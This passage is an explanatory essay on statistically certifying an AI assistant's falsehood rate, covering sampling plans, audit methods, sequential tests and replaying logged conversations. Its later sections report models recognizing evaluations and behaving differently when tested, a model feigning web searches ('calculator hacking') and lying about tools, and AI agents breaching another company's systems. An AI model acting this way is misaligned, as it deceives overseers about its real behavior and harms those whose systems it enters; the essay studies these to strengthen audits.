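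Exact methods give wider intervals or need larger samples, as Thulin (2013) explains in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, and some regulators accept this by requiring exact intervals. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls this drawback modest for Clopper–Pearson. A certifier who can choose the sample size can avoid almost all of it. An assistant at exactly 1% has a 4.95% chance of passing the 299-claim plan and a 4.98% chance of passing the 473-claim plan, both just under the 5% limit. With approximate methods, a certifier who looks for the smallest sample that can pass will tend to pick one where such an assistant has more than a 5% chance of passing. The hypothetical certifier therefore uses Clopper–Pearson.

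### How often a good assistant passes

A plan can keep wrongful passes rare and still refuse most of the systems that deserve a certificate. An **operating characteristic curve** plots the chance of passing against the true rate. If the certifier checks *n* claims and allows *c* errors, an assistant with true rate *p* passes with probability

Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summing over k = 0, 1, …, c

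Each row below gives five points on one plan's curve. Each plan uses the smallest number of claims that keeps the risk of a wrongful pass at or below 5% for the number of errors it allows.

| Claims checked | Errors allowed | True rate 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 47% | 22% | 9% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 67% | 32% | 11% | 5% |
| 913 | 4 | over 99% | 92% | 52% | 15% | 5% |
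| 1,941 | 12 | over 99% | over 99% | 82% | 23% | 5% |

An assistant with a true falsehood rate of 0.5%, half the limit, fails the 299-claim plan 78% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 0.075%, or about one-thirteenth of the limit. Under the severe standard, an 80% chance of passing the zero-error plan requires a true rate of about 1 in 134,000 answers.

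To choose a better plan, the certifier picks a true error rate that should pass (say 0.5%) and how often it should do so (say 80% of the time). The certifier then raises the number of allowed errors one at a time, finding for each the smallest sample that keeps the wrongful-pass risk at 5%. Allowing eleven errors in 1,818 claims gives an assistant with a 0.5% error rate a 79.5% chance of passing, just short of the target. Allowing twelve in 1,941 raises that chance to 82%. Twelve errors is 0.62% of the sample, so the observed rate must be well below 1% to pass.

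The rule of three extends to plans that allow errors. The required sample is about 4.7/t answers for one allowed error, 9.2/t for four and 19.4/t for twelve. For the severe standard, the twelve-error plan requires about 194,400 answers, or more than 1.5 million claims, which is too many for any certifier to have people check one by one.

Even 1,941 claims are too few for an assistant close to the limit. An assistant with a true falsehood rate of 0.8% meets the standard but would fail an audit of that size 77% of the time. It would take roughly 14,000 claims to give it an 80% chance of passing. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies AI policies trained by trial and error, likewise reports that the required number of test runs grows rapidly as the observed failure rate nears the threshold. The developer of such an assistant may find it cheaper to improve it than to pay for a larger audit.

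Comparing two models takes more data than testing one of them against a fixed limit. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts for each model. That is nearly twice the 1,941 claims needed here to certify an assistant at 0.5%.

The share of certificates that are undeserved can exceed the 5% risk of a wrongful pass. Suppose 50 assistants with a falsehood rate of 0.5% and 50 with a rate of exactly 1% apply for a certificate. Under the 299-claim plan, about 11 of the 0.5% assistants and 2 or 3 of the 1% assistants pass, so about 18% of the certificates are undeserved. Under the 1,941-claim plan, about 41 of the 0.5% assistants pass, and the undeserved share falls to about 6%. Certificates are less trustworthy when a plan rarely passes good systems, so users as well as developers have a reason to want the larger sample.

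### Requiring several tests to pass

The assistant has to meet both standards to be certified. If it violates one, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that standard, so the overall risk of a wrongful pass is also at most 5%. This holds for any number of tests, whether or not they use the same answers. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test, and it needs no correction for multiple testing. The certifier would need a correction if passing any single test were enough. With five independent tests, an assistant right at every limit would then have a 23% chance of being certified.

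However, each added test makes a good assistant more likely to fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has a 64% chance of passing both. If the tests share answers, the chance of passing both can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. To have about an 80% chance of passing both independent tests, it needs about a 90% chance of passing each. For an assistant whose error rates are half of each limit, that takes about 2,550 claims, and about 255,000 answers for the severe standard, with 17 errors allowed in each test. A usefulness floor in every sensitive subject adds more tests, and a good assistant with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35% chance of passing them all.

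Each of two published 95% bounds can be too low in up to 5% of audits, so at least one can be too low in up to 10%. If the certifier wants 95% confidence that both bounds hold, it can allow each a 2.5% risk, which raises the zero-error sample for the 1% limit from 299 to 368. *RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on improving the marking instructions of AI graders, works through a case with four bounds and an error allowance of 5%, which needs at least 73 answers even with perfect results.

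### Fixing the plan in advance

These figures hold only if the certifier sets the sample size and the error allowance before seeing any results. Suppose it checks 299 claims, finds one error, and decides to continue to 473, the size that permits one error. An assistant with a falsehood rate of exactly 1% then has two chances to pass, and the risk of wrongly passing it rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the certifier is willing to extend again to 628 claims, the size that permits two errors, the risk is 9.3%, and with no limit on extensions the assistant would eventually pass.

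A certifier can safely stop early to fail an assistant that can no longer pass. Under the 1,941-claim plan, the certifier can stop at the thirteenth error and skip the remaining claims. *CORE-RL* suggests collecting more data only while certification still looks feasible, which is safe if the final sample size and number of allowed errors are already fixed. Sequential designs, which come from product inspection, also allow early passes, but they set stricter limits at each check to compensate.

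Besides changing the sample size after the fact, a certifier could reclassify a borderline error as an opinion, drop a subject in which the assistant did badly, or redraw an unlucky sample. Kaur therefore recommends registering the harm categories, target rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* fixed its random seeds, the numbers that determine which test inputs the computer generates, before the run. The certifier can do the same by publishing its plan and giving a third party the seed for drawing the queries.

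The plan also needs a rule for resubmission. An assistant with a falsehood rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each independent audit, so a developer that submitted it ten times would have about a 40% chance of getting a certificate.

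## Methods borrowed from product inspection, financial audits and election audits

Factories, accountants and election officials have long used samples to judge large collections. The certifier can draw samples in two stages, as factory inspectors do, weight claims using a method from accounting, and stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough, as in election audits.

### Product inspection

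In **acceptance sampling**, a buyer receives goods in lots, which are batches made under essentially the same conditions. An inspector checks a random sample from each lot and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more defective items than a fixed **acceptance number**. The best-known plans are in the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (MIL-STD-105E, 1989). *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) traces the current international standard back to MIL-STD-105E.

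The buyer looks up a plan by lot size and by **acceptable quality level**, the highest average defect rate that counts as satisfactory. For a level of 1% and a lot of 1,201 to 3,200 items, the usual plan is to inspect 125 items and accept the lot if no more than 3 are defective. A "tightened" version allows only 2. The binomial formula gives each plan's chance of accepting a lot:

| True defect rate of the lot | Normal plan (3 allowed) | Tightened plan (2 allowed) |
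|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 87% |
| 2% | 76% | 54% |
| 3% | 48% | 27% |
| 5% | 12% | 5% |

Under the normal plan, a lot with five times the satisfactory defect rate passes about one time in eight. If the certifier used this plan for the 1% standard, an assistant could pass with 3 false claims in 125, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the certifier would need a sample of about 773 claims if three of them were false.

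The plan is lenient because the acceptable quality level mainly protects the producer. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* explains that the producer wants a high chance of acceptance at that level, while the consumer sets a separate criterion for poor lots. The certifier's threshold is like the consumer's criterion, so a certifier who looks up "1%" in these tables will get the wrong plan.

The buyer gets most of its protection from the rules for a series of lots. If the inspector rejects two out of five or fewer consecutive lots, inspection is tightened until five consecutive lots pass. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, acceptance stops until the producer has corrected the problem. A producer with ten accepted lots, few defects and steady production can qualify for smaller samples. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds a procedure for skipping inspection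 of some lots. ISO describes the scheme's purpose as putting economic and psychological pressure on the producer while limiting the consumer's risk from an occasional poor lot.

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, who developed acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories, designed sampling plans that offer two kinds of protection. According to ASTM (2023), one family of plans controls the defect level in each lot, which is close to what the certifier needs. The other limits the average defect rate of everything that leaves inspection, assuming that inspectors check every item in rejected lots and replace the bad ones. With these replacements, even the 125-item plan keeps the average below about 1.6%, however bad the incoming lots are. A certifier can't repair a rejected assistant by removing its false claims, because it hasn't generated most of them yet.

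It's also unclear what the lot would be. ISO intends its scheme for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process, and a new model version is arguably a new process. The first audit of a version is therefore more like inspecting an isolated lot, for which ISO has separate plans. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sampling Inspection Procedures* (1995) adopts those plans and gives their consumer's risk as usually below 10% and always below 13%, which is looser than the certifier's 5%. The switching rules are more useful after certification. Each month's answers from an unchanged configuration could count as a lot, and the certifier could check small samples and tighten the plan after failures. A change in what users ask might also trigger tightening, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

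The tables don't help with severe falsehoods. The Department of Defense limits its plans to quality levels of 0.01% or higher. The severe standard's threshold is exactly 0.01%, and an assistant needs a rate well below that to have a good chance of passing. The Department's 1963 edition lets the buyer inspect every unit for defects that could endanger people and reject the lot if it finds one, but nobody can check every answer an assistant will give.

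**Double sampling** carries over to language models much better. The Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) is designed to reject lots with 10% or more defective items at least 90% of the time. For lots of 401 to 10,000, the inspector checks 34 items. The lot passes if none is defective and fails if four or more are. If one, two or three are defective, the inspector checks another 34 and accepts the lot if the two samples together contain no more than three defective items. A lot with exactly 10% defective passes about 9.4% of the time, which meets the design target. A single-sample plan that allows three defective items would need a sample of 65 for similar protection, whereas the double plan needs about 44 items on average when 1% are defective.

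A double sampling plan is the legitimate way to extend a sample, because it sets the limits for both stages in advance so that their combined risk stays within the allowed level.

### Financial audits

Financial auditors need to estimate how much money is misstated, so counting faulty invoices isn't enough. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the American regulator of public company auditors, defines **tolerable misstatement** as the largest error an account can contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. Suppose this limit is $50,000 for a $1 million account. If the errors in a suitable sample project to $10,000 for the whole account, the auditor may be reasonably assured that the risk of the true total exceeding the limit is acceptably low. If they project to nearly $50,000, that risk may be too high.

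In **monetary-unit sampling**, every dollar recorded in an account has the same chance of selection. The auditor draws dollars at random and examines the invoice each one belongs to, so a $10,000 invoice is 100 times as likely as a $100 invoice to be examined.

The certifier could do the same with users' reliance. Suppose an answer about a tax return makes four claims, and the certifier divides 100 points among them according to how much the user is likely to depend on each. The filing deadline gets 60 points, the late fee 25, the name of the form 10, and the year the form was introduced 5. If any one claim is false, the claim-level rate for this answer is 25%, but the share of reliance that is misplaced is 60% if the false claim is the deadline and only 5% if it is the year. To sample in proportion to reliance, the certifier numbers the points across all answers, draws points at random and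 checks the claims they belong to. The share of draws that land on false claims estimates the share of reliance that is misplaced.

Auditors also have a method for partial errors. If the books show $100 for an invoice that is really for $80, each of its recorded dollars is 20% wrong, and the auditor gives it a **taint** of 0.2. To turn taints into an upper bound, many auditors use the **Stringer bound**. Let u(k) be the Clopper–Pearson upper bound for *k* errors in the sample, and arrange the taints from largest to smallest as t₁, t₂, …, tₘ. Then

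Stringer bound = u(0) + t₁ · [u(1) − u(0)] + t₂ · [u(2) − u(1)] + … + tₘ · [u(m) − u(m−1)]

If every taint is 1, the terms add up to u(m), the ordinary bound. Suppose the certifier draws 473 points and finds two partly false claims, with taints of 0.5 and 0.2. At this sample size, u(0), u(1) and u(2) are 0.631%, 0.999% and 1.325%, so the bound is 0.631 + 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.2 × 0.326, or about 0.88%. If both claims had counted as entirely false, the bound would have been 1.325%. Auditors adopted the Stringer bound without a general proof that it reaches its stated confidence. In simulations, it has usually been too high rather than too low.

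Unlike an invoice, a claim has no recorded value, so someone has to decide how many points it gets. A developer with a say in that decision would have an incentive to favor claims its model gets right. At a minimum, the certifier should assign the points before anyone checks the claims. Taints are also hard to assign. A late fee stated as $100 that should be $80 might have a taint of 0.2, but a deadline stated four days late is useless to someone who relies on it, even though the date is close. The reliance-weighted rate also differs from the rate in the 1% standard, which gives every claim equal weight. The certifier could report it alongside the claim-level rate, but not in place of it.

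According to the PCAOB standard, sampling recorded items can't reveal omitted ones. Similarly, checking the claims in an answer won't reveal a missing warning about a drug interaction. The standard also covers items that an auditor can't examine, perhaps because the paperwork is lost. If treating such an item as misstated wouldn't change the conclusion, the auditor can leave it. The certifier can apply the same test to claims that nobody manages to verify, by checking whether counting them as false would change the conclusion.

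The remaining rule would be dangerous to copy. Financial auditors can accept a higher sampling risk when they have other evidence, such as good internal controls. In one of the standard's illustrations, an auditor who wants an overall risk of 5% can accept a 33% risk of wrongly accepting the account on the sample alone. At that risk, about 110 error-free claims would be enough to meet the 1% standard, instead of 299. But the 33% figure depends on the auditor's estimates of how often controls and other checks would miss a serious error. For a language model, those estimates would largely be guesses about the developer's testing, and a certificate with a stated confidence of 95% shouldn't depend on them.

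### Election audits and tests that can stop early

A **risk-limiting audit** checks whether the reported winner of an election really won. Officials check randomly drawn paper ballots until the evidence for the reported result is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit, often 5%, is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. As in the certifier's test, the null hypothesis is the bad outcome, which here means that the reported winner lost or tied.

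Suppose a candidate reportedly beat a single opponent with 55% of the vote. In one common version, the audit starts with a score of 1. Each sampled ballot for the candidate multiplies the score by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, and each ballot for the opponent multiplies it by 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. The audit confirms the result when the score reaches 20. If the reported share is right, this takes about 600 ballots on average. If the candidate actually got half the votes or fewer, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

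The score comes from the **sequential probability ratio test**, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The test compares how likely the observations are under two hypotheses, which for the assistant can be a falsehood rate of 0.5% and one of 1%. A true claim multiplies the score by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.00505, and a false claim multiplies it by 0.005/0.01, or 0.5. The assistant passes when the score reaches 20. That takes 595 claims if none are false, and each false claim adds about 138 to the number of true claims needed.

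In one possible run, the score reaches about 7.5 after 400 true claims. The next claim is false, so the score drops to about 3.7. If there are no more errors, the assistant passes at claim 734. If the certifier also fails any assistant whose score falls to 0.2, an assistant with an actual falsehood rate of 0.5% passes about 85% of the time, after about 1,470 claims on average. The fixed plan needed 1,941 claims and passed such an assistant 82% of the time. A better assistant, with an actual falsehood rate of 0.1%, needs only about 690 claims on average.

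An ordinary test isn't valid under this kind of monitoring. Suppose the certifier recalculates the Clopper–Pearson bound after every claim, stops as soon as the bound is below 1%, and gives up at 1,941 claims. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% then has 13 chances to pass and passes about 17% of the time, although each bound has a nominal risk of 5%.

We can understand why Wald's score avoids this by treating it as money. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that at least 1% of claims are false. After each claim, the gambler's money is multiplied by

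1 + λ · (0.01 − t)

where *t* is 0 for a true claim and 1 for a false one, and λ is the size of the bet. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the gambler breaks even on average, and if the rate is higher, the gambler loses. A theorem known as Ville's inequality shows that in such a game the chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The certifier can therefore look after every claim and stop at any time, for any reason, without raising the risk of a wrongful pass above 5%. Statisticians call such tests **anytime-valid**.

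A bet of λ = 0.505 reproduces the multipliers of 1.00505 and 0.5. With the largest possible bet, λ = 1/0.99, the score reaches 20 after 299 true claims, but the first false claim reduces it to zero, so this bet is equivalent to the zero-error plan. The gambler can also change the bet before each claim, based on the results so far. The method also handles partial errors, because *t* can take any value between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.505, a half-wrong claim cuts the score by about a quarter. Unlike the Stringer bound, this method has been proven valid.

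The guarantee depends on how claims enter the calculation. Easy claims take minutes to check and hard ones may take days, so if the certifier enters verdicts as soon as they are ready, the early results will come disproportionately from easy claims and the assistant may pass on those alone. The certifier has to enter verdicts in the order the claims were randomly drawn, even if that means waiting. It should also avoid taking several claims in a row from one answer, because their errors may be related. And it needs a maximum sample size, because the test can run for a long time without a decision when an assistant's falsehood rate is between 0.5% and 1%. Failing any assistant still undecided at the maximum keeps the risk of a wrongful pass within 5%.

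When a sample of ballots is inconclusive, election officials can count every ballot. The certifier can keep sampling, but it can never check everything the assistant might say.

### A maker that can adapt

In election audits, officials typically fix the reported results and the list of ballots before rolling dice in public to generate the random selection, so nobody can know in advance which ballots will be checked. The certifier can copy this by freezing the configuration before drawing the queries. This protects a single audit. But while ballots don't change after the count, a developer can train the next version of the model on the queries from the last audit. That can improve the answers to those queries without making the assistant more truthful elsewhere. A factory can also learn what inspectors look for, but knowing which bolts they picked last time usually doesn't help it pass the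 next inspection.

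## Drawing queries that represent real use

The hypothetical assistant's certificate covers the questions its users ordinarily send, so the certifier has to draw its queries at random from those questions. This requires a **sampling frame**, a list of everything that could enter the sample. In the library example, the frame was the 50,000 recorded answers. For a language model, the natural frame is the developer's log of user messages from a recent period. A message missing from the log can't enter the sample, however large the sample is.

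### What belongs on the list

The certifier first decides whether to draw messages, conversations or users. Suppose nine conversations in ten contain one question and the tenth contains 20. The assistant gets 0.5% of its claims wrong in the short conversations and 1.5% wrong in the long ones. Every answer contains the same number of claims. If the certifier draws messages, 69% of them come from long conversations and the expected rate is 1.19%. If it draws conversations and then one message from each, only 10% come from long conversations and the expected rate is 0.60%. The hypothetical standard gives every question equal weight, so the certifier draws messages. Each message then has the same **inclusion probability**, the chance that it enters the sample.

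A message such as "And for a child?" can't be understood without the conversation before it, so the certifier keeps everything up to and including the sampled message and discards what came after. The earlier answers stay as they were, even if an older model wrote them. This can raise the new model's measured falsehood rate if it builds on the older model's mistake, or lower it if the older model had already answered the hardest part of the question.

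The certificate can cover only languages that the fact-checkers read. If they read only English, the certifier should leave other languages out of the sampling frame and say so on the certificate.

Businesses that use the model through the developer's API (its interface for other software) write their own instructions and attach their own tools, so each runs a different configuration. *EduWild* (2026) shows similar variety in a training program for college teachers, where 87 educators built 224 chatbots with their own instructions and files. Nearly half of the 1,744 logged conversations came from the educators who built the chatbots or others in the program, who were mostly trying them out. The researchers analyzed failures only in conversations with the intended users. A certifier should likewise remove trial runs, including those by the developer's own staff.

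The sampling frame should include attached files, because nobody can check a summary of a contract without the contract. The assistant also needs the search and other tools it would normally have. If the developer's systems can't supply the files, the certificate shouldn't cover questions about attached files.

Users who have opted out of sharing their data are harder to cover, because their questions are part of ordinary use but the certifier may have no right to read them. The certifier can still calculate how much this gap could matter. Suppose opted-out users send 20% of the messages, and the upper bound on the falsehood rate for everyone else is 0.6%. The overall rate then stays below 1% only if fewer than 2.6% of the assistant's claims to opted-out users are false. That may be a safe assumption for ordinary errors, but it is less safe for severe falsehoods, since people may opt out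 because they ask about illness or money.

The developer may be able to compare the two groups without anyone reading a message. In the study behind OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, automated tools categorized messages, and the researchers read none of them. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* adds that the researchers ran pre-approved queries in a secure environment and got results only for groups. If the privacy terms allow it, a certifier could ask for the same kind of count to see whether opted-out users ask more about medicine or law.

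The hypothetical certifier lists every message that consumers sent in the past four weeks in the languages its fact-checkers read, along with each message's attachments and the earlier turns of its conversation. The certificate does not cover use by business and API customers, and it states what share of consumer messages is missing because users opted out.

### Drawing the sample from the developer's logs

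The developer holds the logs and wants to pass, so it shouldn't choose the sample. A copyright suit against OpenAI offers a precedent for letting outsiders choose. The New York Times and the other publishers suing the company wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), it compresses old conversations and stores them offline, where only a few details such as the date are searchable. The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. They later agreed to 20 million, which they selected from a list of those details, and OpenAI began retrieving the conversations and removing identifying information. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random and that business, education and API customers were unaffected.

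OpenAI then offered to hand over only the conversations that matched search terms, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample was private and irrelevant. A magistrate judge ordered it to produce the whole sample, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). The search hits alone could not have shown how often ChatGPT reproduced articles, because calculating a rate also requires the conversations in which it didn't. The privacy objection is weaker against an audit, which needs thousands of conversations, or a few hundred thousand for the severe standard, instead of 20 million.

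The publishers had to rely on OpenAI, and on the penalties for misleading a court, for the accuracy of the list and of the conversations it retrieved. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a protocol called NoCherry that requires less trust. For an audit it would work like this:

1. The developer computes a digital fingerprint of each message together with the conversation before it. The fingerprint hides the text, but the developer can't later substitute a different text that matches it.
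2. The developer sends the signed list of fingerprints to several independently run servers, which record when it arrived.
3. A public beacon, run jointly by many organizations, publishes a new random number every three seconds. A number that appears only after the list has arrived determines the sample, so neither the developer nor the certifier can predict or influence it.
4. The developer reveals the selected conversations, and anyone who receives them can check that they match the fingerprints and are the ones the random number picked. If the developer withholds one, the audit fails.

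A developer might still register several versions of the list and present only the one that yields the most favorable sample. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for a list of 1,000 items of which 10 are bad. A single sample of 100 misses all the bad items 35% of the time, but with five secret attempts, the chance that at least one sample misses them all rises to 88%. NoCherry therefore accepts only one list under a name agreed in advance, which works as long as at least one of the required servers is honest.

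The protocol can't show that the developer put every message on the list. To test this, the certifier could send its own messages through ordinary accounts during the sampling period and later ask the developer to identify them on the list. If 5% of messages are missing, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 59 planted messages will be missing too, provided they are as likely to be left out as any others. The list is small, at 67 bytes per item, or 670 megabytes for ten million messages. Compressed archives would be slow to process, but a developer could compute each fingerprint when it first stores the message.

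Removing personal details before people read the conversations protects users but can damage the questions. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) compares seven collections of conversations. In one, 28% of the conversations contain placeholders for names. In another, half contain placeholders for redacted text, web addresses or dates. An assistant can't look up a person whose name is missing, so it may abstain or guess where it would normally answer correctly. It is better to run the assistant on the original conversation inside the developer's secure environment and remove personal details only from the copy that fact-checkers see. That copy still needs to include context that affects the severity of an error, such as the user's kidney disease.

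*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes software from the group OpenMined that lets outside researchers analyze user logs while protecting privacy. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor that runs inside sealed hardware, answers an outsider's questions about the data and issues a certificate. Nobody outside would see the conversations. Only the developer could decrypt the detailed record of the AI auditor's reasoning, so the certifier could check it for mistakes only if the developer shared it. A falsehood audit would therefore still need people to read part of the sample.

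Developers have so far given outsiders much less access than this. After OpenAI's agents breached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that these investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed beforehand. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

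Goyal and colleagues also found that more queries and more computing power helped an auditor estimate how differently small classifiers treated two groups more than access to the classifiers' internals did. A falsehood rate is likewise an average over queries, so a certifier bargaining with a developer should probably give up access to the model's internals before the right to draw queries from the logs.

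### Replaying old conversations with a new model

If the assistant is already in use, the certifier can check the answers it actually gave. Before release, the certifier has to ask the new model questions from past users. In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested how well this method predicts behavior after release. They drew user messages at random from past ChatGPT conversations, kept the earlier turns and had a newer model write the next answer. An AI grader then checked these answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or lying about tools. After each release, the team used the same grader on the new model's real answers and compared the rates of misbehavior.

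The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, the API, the coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The forecasts and the real rates share these exclusions, so comparing the two can't show how much the exclusions matter.

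When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 (54%). These cases all concern disallowed content, such as hate, harassment and sexual material, because the existing test covers nothing else. Three of that test's six misses were on extremism, where it found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16.

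A forecast that takes much less compute is to assume that the previous model's rates will continue. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real rates, the team registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this forecast, and the results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was slightly worse. Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes the old rates hard to beat. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases.

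OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2.

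Williams and colleagues traced the errors to two sources, the replay environment and the age of the messages. To measure the effect of the environment, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Apart from sampling error, any difference from its real rates had to come from the environment, for example from tools that behaved differently. To measure the effect of older messages, they had GPT-5.4 answer messages from GPT-5.2's conversations. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the replay software and ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed this. Rates also varied from week to week within a release, so recent conversations are probably the best to replay.

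The study measured misbehavior, not falsehood in general. The closest of its 20 categories, "fabricated facts", covers information that the model presented as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise, so honest mistakes don't count. The simulation predicted 127 such answers per 100,000, and the real rate was 322. The previous model's rate of 268 would have been a better forecast.

If replayed answers understated an assistant's falsehood rate by the same factor, an apparent rate of 0.5% would mean a real rate of about 1.3%. The upper confidence bound would not reveal this error, but a certifier can look for it by replaying a model already in use and comparing the replayed answers with the logged ones. Even so, a certificate issued before release should be provisional until the certifier has checked a sample of real answers.

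### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Models are much less likely to recognize a replayed conversation as a test than a question written as one. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts and asked whether each came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 99–100% of traditional tests, which included coding benchmarks, competition mathematics and tests for scheming. It seems to have recognized most of the traditional tests from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

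A model that recognizes a test may be more careful than usual. It could search more, hedge more or decline questions it would normally guess at, and the audit would underestimate its ordinary falsehood rate. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns that models may easily identify current deception tests as artificial. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Telling the model that it is talking to real users doesn't solve the problem. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that had been told this still put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15% to 55%.

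It is safer to use queries that don't look like a test, because a certifier can't know in advance how much an assistant will change its behavior if it suspects one. Suspecting a test doesn't always change what a model does. In *Trilemma* (2026), some AI agents deceived others about as often when they suspected a test as when they didn't. Many false claims are also plain mistakes, which a model can't avoid just by noticing the test.

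Even if the model doesn't detect which queries are being replayed, the developer knows and could run them on a better model. Logged answers avoid this problem because the assistant gave them before anyone drew the sample.

### Public conversations and flagged conversations

Outsiders without access to the logs can replay conversations that people have made public. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free use of ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. The team also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and was right 64% of the time. Outsiders could use this method to compare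 models from developers that won't share their logs, but it isn't accurate enough to certify a 1% limit, because a model with an estimated rate of 0.5% could easily have a real rate of 1.2%.

WildChat may be a worse guide to falsehoods than this average suggests. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehavior linked to tools and longer tasks. These include fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and lying about tools. WildChat's conversations are also short. About two-thirds of those replayed had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

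Newer collections are closer to current use:

| Collection | How conversations entered it | Period | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-4.8M | Users agreed to publication in return for free access | March 2023 to July 2025 | About 2.5 million conversations after one study's filtering |
| ShareChat | Users of five chatbots shared them publicly | April 2023 to October 2025 | 129,584 conversations |
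| Paid panel | US volunteers donated their ChatGPT and Gemini histories | July to October 2025 | 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 people |

Each source has its own bias. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), the study that filtered WildChat-4.8M, found huge spikes in the daily number of conversations late in the period. ShareChat, which *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) analyzes, contains only conversations that somebody chose to share, and 73% of them come from ChatGPT. The panel, described in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), doesn't depend on a developer's cooperation, but it leaves out anyone unwilling to share their history for money. All three end by October 2025, almost a year before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

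The results of Suh and Chang suggest that a certifier cannot make a public collection representative just by matching its mix of topics to the assistant's real traffic. They trained a classifier to identify which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. When they matched pairs of collections on topic, purpose, length and the way users followed up, the classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell by only three to six percentage points, to between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. The remaining differences could also affect the falsehood rate.

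The user-flagged conversations in the GPT-6 Astra card are a convenience sample, one used because it is easy to get. OpenAI says that its error rates on them are not production rates, and they can't be converted because nobody knows how likely each conversation was to enter the sample. Users can flag only the errors they notice, so the falsehoods that mislead people most successfully are the least likely to appear. If users report one wrong opening time in 50 but one wrong drug dose in 5,000, the sample will underrepresent wrong drug doses by a factor of 100 relative to wrong opening times.

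The same card uses deployment simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks to forecast misaligned behavior. OpenAI could add a grader that checks factual claims, apply the method to ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and publish a forecast of the falsehood rate before each release.

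## Sampling more heavily where errors are likely or severe

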